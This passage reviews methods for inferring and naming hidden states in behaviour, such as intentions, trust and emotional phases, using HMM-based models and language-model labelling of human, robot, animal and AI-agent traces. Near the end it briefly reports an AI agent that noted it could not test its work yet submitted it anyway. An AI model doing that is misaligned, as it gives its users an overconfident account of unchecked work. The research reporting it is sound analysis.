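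The Factorial AMM also had lower errors than an ordinary AMM with one state per combination, such as 0.34 against 0.69 in TeamBoxWorld with a quarter of the labels. This is weaker evidence for separate factors than it looks, because in BoxWorld with constant factors and full labels, the two methods learned equally accurate policies but had state errors of 0.22 and 0.55. That gap must come from something other than the policy, such as how each method decodes the states or how the score counts a step with one factor right and the other wrong.

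Orlov-Savko and colleagues acknowledge that all of the data came from simulations. The labels "fatigue" and "trust" were correct because the researchers had programmed workers with those properties. A simulated worker with low trust never used the drone. A real worker might leave the drone on the ground because it is slow or because the kit is nearby, so an observer would have better grounds for the label "does not use the drone" than for "does not trust it".

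### How much the expert's dynamics contribute

The Factorial AMM's results also depend on an expert knowing exactly how the hidden factors change. An experiment on teams gives an idea of how much that knowledge helps. *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2022) presents the Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL), which fits an AMM to each member of a team and, unlike the Factorial AMM, can learn Tx along with the policy.

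In the Movers task, a person and a robot carry heavy boxes to a flag, and each box takes both of them to lift. In Cleanup, they carry light bags that one can lift alone. The latent state is the place a team member plans to go next, either one of three pick-up points or one of two drop-off points. The person and the robot may plan to go to different places, so the demonstrations include poor teamwork.

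The researchers first simulated both team members. They trained BTIL on 20 labelled demonstrations, with and without 180 unlabelled ones. The table gives the state error for the simulated person. The first column of figures is a baseline, the error under a policy that makes every action equally likely and so contains no information about behaviour.

| Task | Uninformative policy | 20 labelled | 20 labelled and 180 unlabelled |
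|---|---|---|---|
| Movers, Tx known | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Movers, Tx learned | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Cleanup, Tx known | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cleanup, Tx learned | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

With the true Tx, the destination was inferred correctly on 71% of steps in Movers and 82% in Cleanup, even using the uninformative policy. This is possible because visible events reveal much of the plan. For example, once the team has picked up a box, the next destination is very probably a drop-off point. An expert who supplies exact dynamics therefore supplies much of the information needed to infer the destination, and real experts are unlikely to know the probabilities that precisely.

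The unlabelled demonstrations made the learned policy more accurate in all four cases, but they substantially reduced the state error in Movers only when Tx was known. They help more reliably with predicting what someone will do than with inferring what they intend. The gain is still useful because unlabelled demonstrations are much easier to collect than labelled ones.

### Labels from the people doing the task

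Seo and Unhelkar also had 33 people label their own intentions while playing both games on a website with a computer-controlled robot. Every five steps, and whenever the state of a box or bag changed, the game froze until the player selected a destination. Players could also press a button to report a change of plan. The game marked the chosen destination with a red circle and let players pick up or drop things only there.

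The researchers obtained 66 traces of Movers and 99 of Cleanup, with a label for every step. They trained BTIL on two thirds of the traces and tested it on the rest.

| Share of training traces with labels | State error, Movers | State error, Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| none (random baseline) | 0.72 | 0.77 |

With a fifth of the labels, about nine traces of Movers, the model identified the player's destination on 80% of steps. This is the best evidence in this line of work that a few labels are enough to recover named intentions from human behaviour. But the random baseline learned nothing from the traces, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would have done with the same traces and no labels.

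The way the researchers collected the labels probably made the task easier. Because players could act only at the place they had marked, their behaviour had to match their labels at every pick-up and drop-off. The frequent questions may also have made them plan more deliberately. An average game of Movers lasted 68 steps and stopped about 15 times to question the player, which would be unacceptable in an operating theatre. Players who wanted to follow the robot also could not say so, because the menu contained only places.

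BTIL stores a table entry for every situation, so it cannot handle large or continuous environments. IDIL, which Seo and Unhelkar published in 2024, replaces the tables with neural networks. It infers the intents with its current model, updates the policy and the intent dynamics separately, and repeats. With labels for 20% of the traces, it identified the intent on 93% of steps in a simulated task with three landmarks to visit and on 83% with five landmarks. On the 66 human traces of Movers, a small task, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 20% for guessing. This was well below BTIL's 80% with the same share of labels, although IDIL treated the robot as part of the surroundings.

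In Movers, the labels made almost no difference to IDIL's performance. It earned an average reward of −68.3 without labels and −68.2 with them, close to the human players' −67.6. An algorithm with no latent states did slightly better than either version, at −65.6, so a program can learn to carry the boxes without representing anyone's intentions.

### Teams and coaching

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) extends the neural approach to teams whose members see only their immediate surroundings. With a fifth of the traces labelled, its Deep Team Imitation Learner (DTIL) identified the current subtask of simulated agents on 57% to 78% of steps, compared with 25% to 50% for guessing. Seo and Unhelkar report no such accuracy for the version without labels, because nothing would connect its learned values to the actual subtasks.

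A list of named intents can be enough for a useful product. The coaching system Socratic learns its model with BTIL, and in a randomised trial Seo and colleagues found that its prompts significantly improved team performance. They acknowledge that other latent factors may also affect behaviour, but modelled only intent to keep the design simple. The omission did little harm here, because Socratic looks for mismatched destinations and needs only a list of destinations to find them.

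### States missing from the list

A model with a fixed list of states cannot reveal a state the expert did not think of. The probabilities of the listed states always add up to one, so the model still assigns one of the existing names to behaviour with any other cause.

The model may also assign a high probability to the wrong label. Suppose the list for the transit line contains "to A" and "to E", and in each state the passenger moves in the expected direction with probability 0.95 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.05. One day she rides from E to C to see a friend, then goes home. If the two states are equally likely at the start and the state does not change on the way out, her two moves to the left give "to A" a probability of 99.7%. The model then infers that she changed her destination to E when she reached C. Every step gets a label with high probability, but the label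 for the trip out is wrong because she never intended to go to A.

The probability of the whole trace is a better warning sign than the state probabilities, which do not reveal the problem on their own. If the model assigns a probability of one in a hundred to a passenger changing destination at C, one such trip is unremarkable, but one every Friday is a reason to reconsider the list of labels. The model can show that something is missing, but a person has to notice this and work out what it is.

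Labelling more traces doesn't help fix an incomplete list of states if the annotators have to use the same list. If the only options are levels of urgency and fatigue, an annotator who watches an injured rescue worker make poor choices will probably choose "high fatigue", and the algorithm then treats that label as certain. Allowing annotators to answer "none of these" would at least preserve evidence that the list is incomplete, although the methods described so far have no state for such an answer.

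Seo and Unhelkar call the need for a finite, known set of intents the key limitation of IDIL, and they repeat the point for DTIL, noting that real subtasks may be hard to define in advance. How serious this limitation is depends on the model's purpose. A warehouse has a fixed number of shelves, so a list of destinations can be nearly complete. But if the labels were fixed in advance, a biologist who wants to know whether a species has an undescribed behaviour would lose the main reason for fitting a model.

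### Examples for known states, room for new ones

Experts can compromise by describing the known states in advance and letting a nonparametric prior add others. Qarout, Raykov and Little (2021) do this in *Few-Shot Time Series Segmentation Using Prototype-Defined Infinite Hidden Markov Models* for signals such as recordings of brain activity. An expert picks a few typical stretches of each known state as its prototypes instead of labelling whole traces.

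Transitions follow a sticky HDP-HMM. Each state has a small neural network that predicts the next value of the signal, y, from a window h of recent values:

y = Σ wⱼ φ(distance between h and cⱼ) + noise.

The cⱼ are reference patterns called centres, φ is a fixed function that converts each distance into a response, and the weights wⱼ set how much each response counts. Qarout and colleagues place the centres near the average of the expert's examples for that state and learn the weights from the data. A state for epileptic seizures therefore starts with patterns that resemble seizures.

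They chose this design partly because learning such networks without guidance is ill-posed, meaning the data do not determine a single good solution. They also expected a more flexible description of each state to reduce the number of redundant states.

The number of states can still vary. The algorithm starts with many more networks than it is likely to need, and the data determine which ones it uses. Qarout and colleagues add that stick-breaking can also create unseen states, though for most networks this requires more complicated sampling methods. So the model could in principle add new states, but their experiments do not test whether it finds them.

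The first experiment fitted the model, without labels, to 10,000 time steps generated from six known states. The model assigned 95% of steps to the right state, compared with 53% for an infinite HMM with a simple linear model in each state. The result shows that an adequate description of each state matters a great deal. However, the test favoured the model, because the data came from the same kind of network that it uses.

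The second experiment used brain recordings from a public data set on epilepsy. The researchers fitted one network to seizures and another to everything else, then assigned each new stretch of recording to the network that fitted it better. With 5% of the data for training, accuracy was above 80%. A larger neural network needed 40% of the data to match the smaller networks, and did better with more. Examples are an efficient way to define states when labelled data are scarce. But because both classes were defined in advance, the method could not find new states.

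"Everything else" combined four conditions that the original data set had recorded separately: eyes open, eyes closed, activity from an area with a tumour, and activity from a healthy area. Researchers could use the same data to test discovery by giving the model examples of seizures and one of these conditions, then checking whether it creates separate states for the other three.

Qarout and colleagues do not discuss who would name a new state. Whoever chose the examples named the known states, but a new state has only a number. After fitting, an expert has to decide whether it is real and name it, as biologists do with movement states.

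Existing names need checking too. The published algorithm redraws the centres of each state around the average of the observations currently assigned to it, so a known state may gradually absorb a similar new behaviour while keeping its old name. Running the expert's original examples through the finished model would show whether they still fall into the states they were meant to define.

For the passenger, examples of trips to A and E would allow a third state if she began to turn round at C, but they still would not distinguish trips home from trips to the dentist.

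### Who can label trust or fatigue?

A destination is relatively easy to label because the person usually arrives there. Trust and fatigue have no such visible outcome. An expert in human factors can define them and choose how to measure them, but cannot see how much a particular worker trusts a drone. The label has to come from the worker's own report, physiological measurements or the conditions of the experiment.

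Orlov Savko, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *RW4T Dataset*, recorded 20 people delivering medical kits in a simulated disaster, with help from a drone that failed 30% of the time. Each person completed five trials of two and a half minutes. The simulation paused every 75 seconds so that participants could rate their workload, their trust in the drone and their engagement from 1 to 5. Sensors recorded pupil size 60 times a second and heart rate once a second. To vary the workload, the researchers also had participants respond to buttons that changed colour, as often as every five seconds in the demanding periods.

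The ratings are the most direct evidence of trust, but they are sparse. If the drone fails ten seconds after a rating, more than a minute passes before the participant can report a loss of trust. A model that needs a label for every step has to assume the missing values, for example by carrying each rating forward until the next one. Orlov Savko and colleagues also note that self-reports are subjective and that asking for them can disrupt the task. Two people with the same level of trust may give different ratings, so it is safer to compare ratings from the same person than ratings from different people.

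Physiological measurements are continuous and don't interrupt anyone, but they are indirect. A faster heartbeat may reflect workload, excitement or physical effort. Karbouj (2026) describes a data set on 47 people solving visual search puzzles, in which eye measurements could distinguish levels of workload that the participants had rated themselves. Zand, Wylie and colleagues, in *Cognitive Fatigue Assessment Using Physiological Sensors during Human-Robot Interaction*, recorded heart signals and skin conductance from 16 people alongside their self-reported fatigue. A program trained on such data learns to predict what people would say about themselves, so it is a convenient substitute for asking them but can't show that their answers were right.

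Experimental conditions offer a more independent check. *MOCAS* (2022), a data set on people monitoring several camera feeds, used tasks designed to produce particular levels of workload and confirmed that they did. If ratings, pupil size and task difficulty all rise together, "high workload" is a well-supported label, at least on average. Trust is harder to check this way. In the disaster simulation, the drone failed at the same rate for everyone, so the ratings could not be compared with differences in reliability.

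The researchers added the intent labels in this data set afterwards, based on which rescue sites each participant visited. A participant who set out for one site, changed her mind and went to another could receive the wrong label for the first part of the trip. A model that predicts these labels well predicts where people will go next, which is useful but not quite the same as identifying what they intend.

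Entering labels for trust or fatigue as certainties is therefore risky. A safer method would treat each rating as a measurement with a known error rate, as the 2019 algorithm does with change points. Suppose a participant's behaviour alone suggests a 30% chance that she trusts the drone, but she gives it a high trust rating. If such ratings are right 80% of the time whether trust is high or low, the probability that she trusts the drone becomes (0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%, whereas the Factorial AMM would record it as 100%.

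## Can perception or a language model supply the meaning instead of an expert?

Labelling behaviour takes a lot of expert time. For *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, annotating 200 short clips took about 40 hours, or 12 minutes per clip. Researchers have therefore tried two other sources of meaning. A robot can tie a state to the objects its sensors detect, and a language model trained on human text can name the state.

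### Skills tied to objects

Niekum, Chitta and colleagues, in *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration*, taught a two-armed robot to assemble part of a small IKEA table. A person moved the robot's arms through the whole task eight times. The robot recorded the positions of its arms and grippers ten times a second, and a camera tracked the tabletop and the table leg by visual tags. A program then turned the recordings into a plan:

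1. A Bayesian nonparametric HMM divides the recordings into motion categories, which are rules for predicting the next pose, as in keypoint-MoSeq.
2. A clustering step ties each segment to one of the objects, to the robot's torso or to nothing. If a reach is tied to the table leg, the robot can repeat it when the leg lies somewhere else.
3. The program creates one node for each motion category and connects the nodes in the order the demonstrations followed.
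4. It splits nodes that seem to combine different skills.
5. Wherever the plan branches, it trains a classifier to choose the next node from the current positions of the robot and the objects.

The split in step 4 is necessary because similar movements can serve different purposes. The HMM may barely distinguish a small twist of the wrist during a grasp from the twisting that drives in a screw. The program therefore groups the examples in a node by what came just before them. It splits the node if the groups involve different objects, lead to different next steps or differ significantly in duration.

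Niekum and colleagues tested four versions of the system on ten new arrangements of the parts. The robot had to pick up the leg, insert it into the tabletop, change arms and screw it in until it stood by itself. An operator could help by nudging an object or the robot's hand up to 5 centimetres. The table shows the number of successes.

| Version | Leg close and straight (4 trials) | Leg too far away (3 trials) | Leg at a difficult angle (3 trials) | Nudges per success |
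|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any skill can follow any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Plan without splitting | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Plan with splitting | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Plan with splitting and human corrections | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 |

Splitting raised successes from zero to seven. This is good evidence that the split nodes represent different skills, because a robot that confuses grasping with screwing cannot build the table. Few of the labelling studies include such a practical test of whether two states are really different.

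A person made the corrections by stopping the robot when it was failing and guiding its arms through the rest of the task. One correction showed it how to grasp the leg again after a miss, and another showed it how to pull a distant leg closer first. The program added both to the original demonstrations and segmented everything from scratch. The experiment had only three trials for each difficult arrangement, and the arrangements were chosen to resemble the corrected failures. It therefore shows that corrections can fix the problems they address, but not how well they carry over to other problems. Further corrections did not help with the small, random errors the robot made when inserting the screw.

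### A state a robot can recognise

Anyone who corrects the robot has to know what it is supposed to achieve, but the program records only the movement and not the reason for it, just as a change-point report omits the expert's reason for marking a change. The nodes in the finished plan still have no names, only an arm, an ID number and sometimes an A or B to mark a split.

These states are grounded in Harnad's sense because they are tied to perception, which is what Niekum and colleagues mean by "semantically grounded". They are also easier to describe because they are linked to objects that people chose and already have words for. A program could therefore turn a node into a phrase such as "right arm, moves relative to the tabletop". But labelling it "attaching the leg" requires knowing what a table is for, and the recordings don't contain that information.

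The robot's categories also differ from those people use. The program segments each arm separately, so the same grasp becomes two states when done with the left and right hands, although most people would call both "grasping". It can also split a movement into two states only because its duration varies, and everyday language may have no words for the two versions.

For the passenger on the transit line, this method could tie state 2 to station E. It might also split state 2 into trips home and trips to the dentist, labelled 2-A and 2-B, if they usually followed different events, such as a full day at A and a short stop at C. The observer could then predict from the earlier events which one comes next. The train journeys alone can't provide this much, but someone would still have to find out which state represents trips to the dentist.

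*Learning Grounded Finite-State Representations from Unstructured Demonstrations*, a longer paper on the same work by Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, explains that the researchers wanted to avoid manual segmentation because dividing a task into useful skills by hand can require knowledge of the robot's joints and internal representations, which an ordinary user lacks. Their method doesn't need that kind of expert, but it still needs someone who can do the task and notice when the robot gets it wrong.

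### Naming events before finding states

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, reverse the biologists' usual order by naming events before they look for states. They studied an AI agent that tests computer security, and recorded 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with at most 20 turns per run. The raw traces contain typed commands and the text that came back, which vary too much in their details for a simple model. The method has four steps:

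1. A language model reads the traces from all 20 runs on a machine and proposes categories. Action categories describe what the agent did, and observation categories describe how useful the reply was and which part of the system it concerned.
2. The language model merges categories that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It assigns an action category and an observation category to every step.
4. An automata-learning algorithm called Alergia arranges these simplified traces in a tree and merges points from which the agent tends to continue in the same way. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them.

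Every state in the chain therefore has a readable name from the start, without any expert, but the name describes an event, not the agent's reason for acting. On one machine, after finding the weakness it needed, the agent succeeded immediately in 30% of cases and did something else first in the other 70%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call these extra steps inefficient, but say they "do not know exactly why" the agent takes one of them. The reason could be caution, habit or a failure to use what the agent had just found, and the state would have the same name in each case.

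The names can also fail to distinguish two states. Alergia keeps states with the same name apart if different behaviour tends to follow them. Suppose passengers who board at E ride through to A, while those who board at D get off at C. Two states, one for each group, would then share the name "Rode left, arrived at C". They differ in the passengers' destination, which the observer wanted to label, but the name doesn't include it.

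The chains can also be large. One had 57 states, but 20 runs of at most 20 turns provide no more than 400 steps, or about seven per state, so many of its probabilities must be rough estimates. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced this chain to seven states by keeping only the shortest routes to success. On another machine, they simplified a 41-state chain by merging groups of connected states, but one merged group hid a step that was important to the agent's success.

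Some evidence suggests that the chains contain useful information. A smaller language model, Ministral 14B, succeeded in 1 of 60 runs without help and in 23 of 60 when a program used the chains to suggest one step at a time. The smaller model had to sort its steps into the named categories to follow its position in the chain, so the names were clear enough for a second model to use. However, the program also supplied commands from earlier runs and checked for repetition and dead ends, so it is unclear how much the names contributed.

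The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash both acted as the agent and wrote the categories. No person has tested the names yet, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan to study whether users find the chains understandable.

### Emotional phases and a circular test

A language model can also provide the standard for judging discovered states. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* does this for 57 mock consultations between doctors and patients. Other programs first rated how positive and energetic each patient utterance was. A plain HMM and a sticky HDP-HMM then divided the ratings into phases. The phases had no human labels, so the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to divide each transcript into phases and give each phase a short name, such as "guarded withdrawal". They used state matching to pair the HMM states with these names.

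| Measure | Plain HMM | Sticky HDP-HMM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a phase, in utterances | 3.04 | 9.66 |
| Share of phases with only one utterance | 56% | 6% |
| Shared information with GPT-5.4's phases | 0.229 | 0.431 |
| Agreement on boundaries, within one utterance | 0.266 | 0.302 |
| Agreement on whole segments | 0.043 | 0.077 |

All three comparison scores run from 0 to 1. The shared-information score, normalised mutual information, measures how much one division of the conversation reveals about the other. The sticky model did better on it in 48 of the 57 consultations. The last score is the strictest, because a segment has to match in its start, end and label. This score was 0.077, which gives almost no support for attaching GPT-5.4's names to the sticky model's segments.

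The comparison also favours long phases by design. The prompt defined a phase as "a sustained affective state that persists across multiple utterances" and said that small changes do not start a new one. It also allowed at most eight labels, matching the sticky model's cap on states. GPT-5.4's phases lasted 14.18 utterances on average and, unsurprisingly, resembled the sticky model's phases more than the plain HMM's. The sticky model fits this definition of a phase better, but the researchers chose the definition, and a clinician might prefer a different one.

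A useful control would be random phases of the same average length, like those Hoernle and colleagues included in their museum study. The consultations had roughly 60 patient utterances each. By a rough calculation, five boundaries placed at random in a conversation of that length would score about 0.2 for agreement with GPT-5.4's boundaries. The sticky model's score of 0.302 is only modestly higher.

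In a second experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the doctor's next reply with and without a summary of the current emotional phase, then judged the replies. It chose the reply written with the summary in 71% of the 28 consultations where the current phase was recent, but none of the average ratings over all 57 consultations changed significantly. A model that judges its own writing may favour features it tends to produce, whether or not they would help a patient. GPT-5.4 was also given the real doctor's next reply when judging, which makes the test less circular, but the summary did not significantly improve the ratings for similarity to that reply.

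The sticky model finds its phases without GPT-5.4, so the circularity affects only the evidence for them. The researchers plan to replace the language model with human raters. Asking several clinicians to mark phases without seeing either model's output would show whether GPT-5.4's phases are a reasonable substitute for theirs.

### How often do machine-written labels match people's?

The best evidence on sequences of behaviour comes from AI agents, whose traces contain text that a language model can read directly. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a three-level list of labels, with 10 broad actions, such as planning and executing, divided into 46 narrower types and 120 very specific ones. People and three recent language models then labelled quotes from traces. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect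 agreement.

| Labels | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 broad actions | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| 46 narrower types | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| 120 specific types | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.59 to 0.76 |

For broad actions, the best models agreed with a person nearly as well as two people agreed with each other. This comparison used only 36 quotes, so small differences mean little, but it suggests that a language model can do much of the routine labelling when the labels are broad and well defined.

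For the most specific labels, however, models agreed with one another far more than they agreed with a person. Part of the reason may be that the comparison between models counted only passages that all three had labelled. The models also learned from similar text, which may give them the same tendencies. A researcher who used a second model to check the first would conclude that the labels were fairly reliable, although a person would choose a different label about two thirds of the time. People disagreed with one another just as often, so many of these distinctions may have no clear right answer.

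Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, applied the 10 broad labels on a much larger scale. They had the language model GPT-OSS-120B label 947,383 steps by agents based on 80 models, but compared its labels with only one person's, on 56 steps. The overall kappa was 0.30, much lower than for the same labels in the study by Gao and colleagues. That study used a different language model and an easier task, in which the annotators didn't also have to decide which passages to label.

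The disagreements were systematic. The person found planning in 11 of the 56 steps and the language model in 22. The person found 13 operations on the agent's memory, such as updating a to-do list, and the language model found none. Yet when Zhao and colleagues split each agent's traces on a task into two random halves, the share of labelled passages that the language model classed as planning was almost the same in both, with a reliability of 0.96. Agents that scored high on a combined trait called "planful" also tended to succeed more often.

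These results are compatible because the language model may consistently detect something that differs between agents and helps them succeed, but that a person would not call planning. Using more traces makes such a measure more stable, but does not make "planning" a more accurate name for it. The comparison with one annotator is too small to establish whether the name is wrong, since another person might have agreed with the language model more often.

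How researchers choose the test cases also affects the scores. In *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (2025), a language model sorted 60 short texts into six behaviours, such as freezing or running after the crowd. Two graduate students labelled the same texts and agreed on 44. The language model ranked their label first for 39 of these (89%) and second for the other five. Leaving out the 16 texts on which the students disagreed removes the hardest cases, so the 89% overstates how well the model would do on all 60.

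### Labels from video

Animals produce no text, so a program has to label their behaviour from video. *Rodent-Bench* (Heap, Casado Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could mark when mice and rats groomed, scratched, froze or interacted in videos of up to 35 minutes. It concluded that none was good enough to assist a researcher. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best on grooming and was close to chance on scratching and freezing. By comparison, a program trained specifically to detect scratching had found 97.6% of the scratching in unseen videos from the same source.

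Freezing is hard to identify because it looks like rest. A frozen animal is alert and afraid, with its ears turned forward, and some of the episodes lasted less than a second. It would be easy to recognise that the animal isn't moving, but the label "freezing" also describes its condition. The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may do much better. Heap and colleagues had no human scores on the same videos, so they could not compare the models with an average human annotator.

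Goulart, Shuler and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Use of Vision Language Model Driven Extraction of Mouse Behavior*, improved a general video model's results with better prompts, processed video frames and a few examples labelled by people. They report strong scores for all behaviours, including freezing and fleeing, without retraining the model. Labelling a few examples takes much less work than labelling a whole data set, but the method still uses the expert's judgement.

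Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to do without human labels in *BehaviorVLM*. For a group of three mice, their program first divides each mouse's behaviour into short clips, deliberately using more categories than necessary. A video model describes each clip, and a language model merges neighbouring clips with similar descriptions and names the result. Unlike the model that Ritter and colleagues used, the video model is shown the other mice, so it can distinguish a chase from a mouse simply running forward.

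The data set includes human labels for chasing, huddling and two kinds of contact. Ke and colleagues kept these out of the labelling process, which made them well suited to testing the names, but the paper reports no agreement score. It does print the names for one minute of video, which allows a simple consistency check. Between about 35 and 39 seconds, the same interaction appears as "oral genital contact" on one mouse's timeline and "chase" on its partner's. Both names could be partly right, since a mouse can follow another closely enough to touch it. But a researcher counting chases would get different totals depending on which mouse's timeline they used.

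### Predicting something outside the labels

Besides checking whether people agree with a label, researchers can test whether it predicts something that the labelling program did not use. Gao and colleagues noticed that one software agent wrote that it could not test its work but submitted it anyway. They looked for the same pattern in 32 other runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. If the pattern were unrelated to the outcome, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

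The researchers found a clearer difference near the end of the runs. Reflection, in which an agent examines its own earlier work, made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones. Over whole runs, the shares were almost equal. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and confirming the result would take a new set of runs. Even then, it would show that the label is useful for spotting trouble, not that the agent was reflecting as a person does.

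*MTT-Bench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) trained video models to predict which mice are dominant. On new videos, the predictions closely matched the ranking from the tube test, in which two mice meet in a narrow tube and one has to back out. A contest between the animals is a better check on the label "dominant" than another model's output. But the models needed annotated videos to learn from, and researchers had already decided that dominance means winning in the tube.
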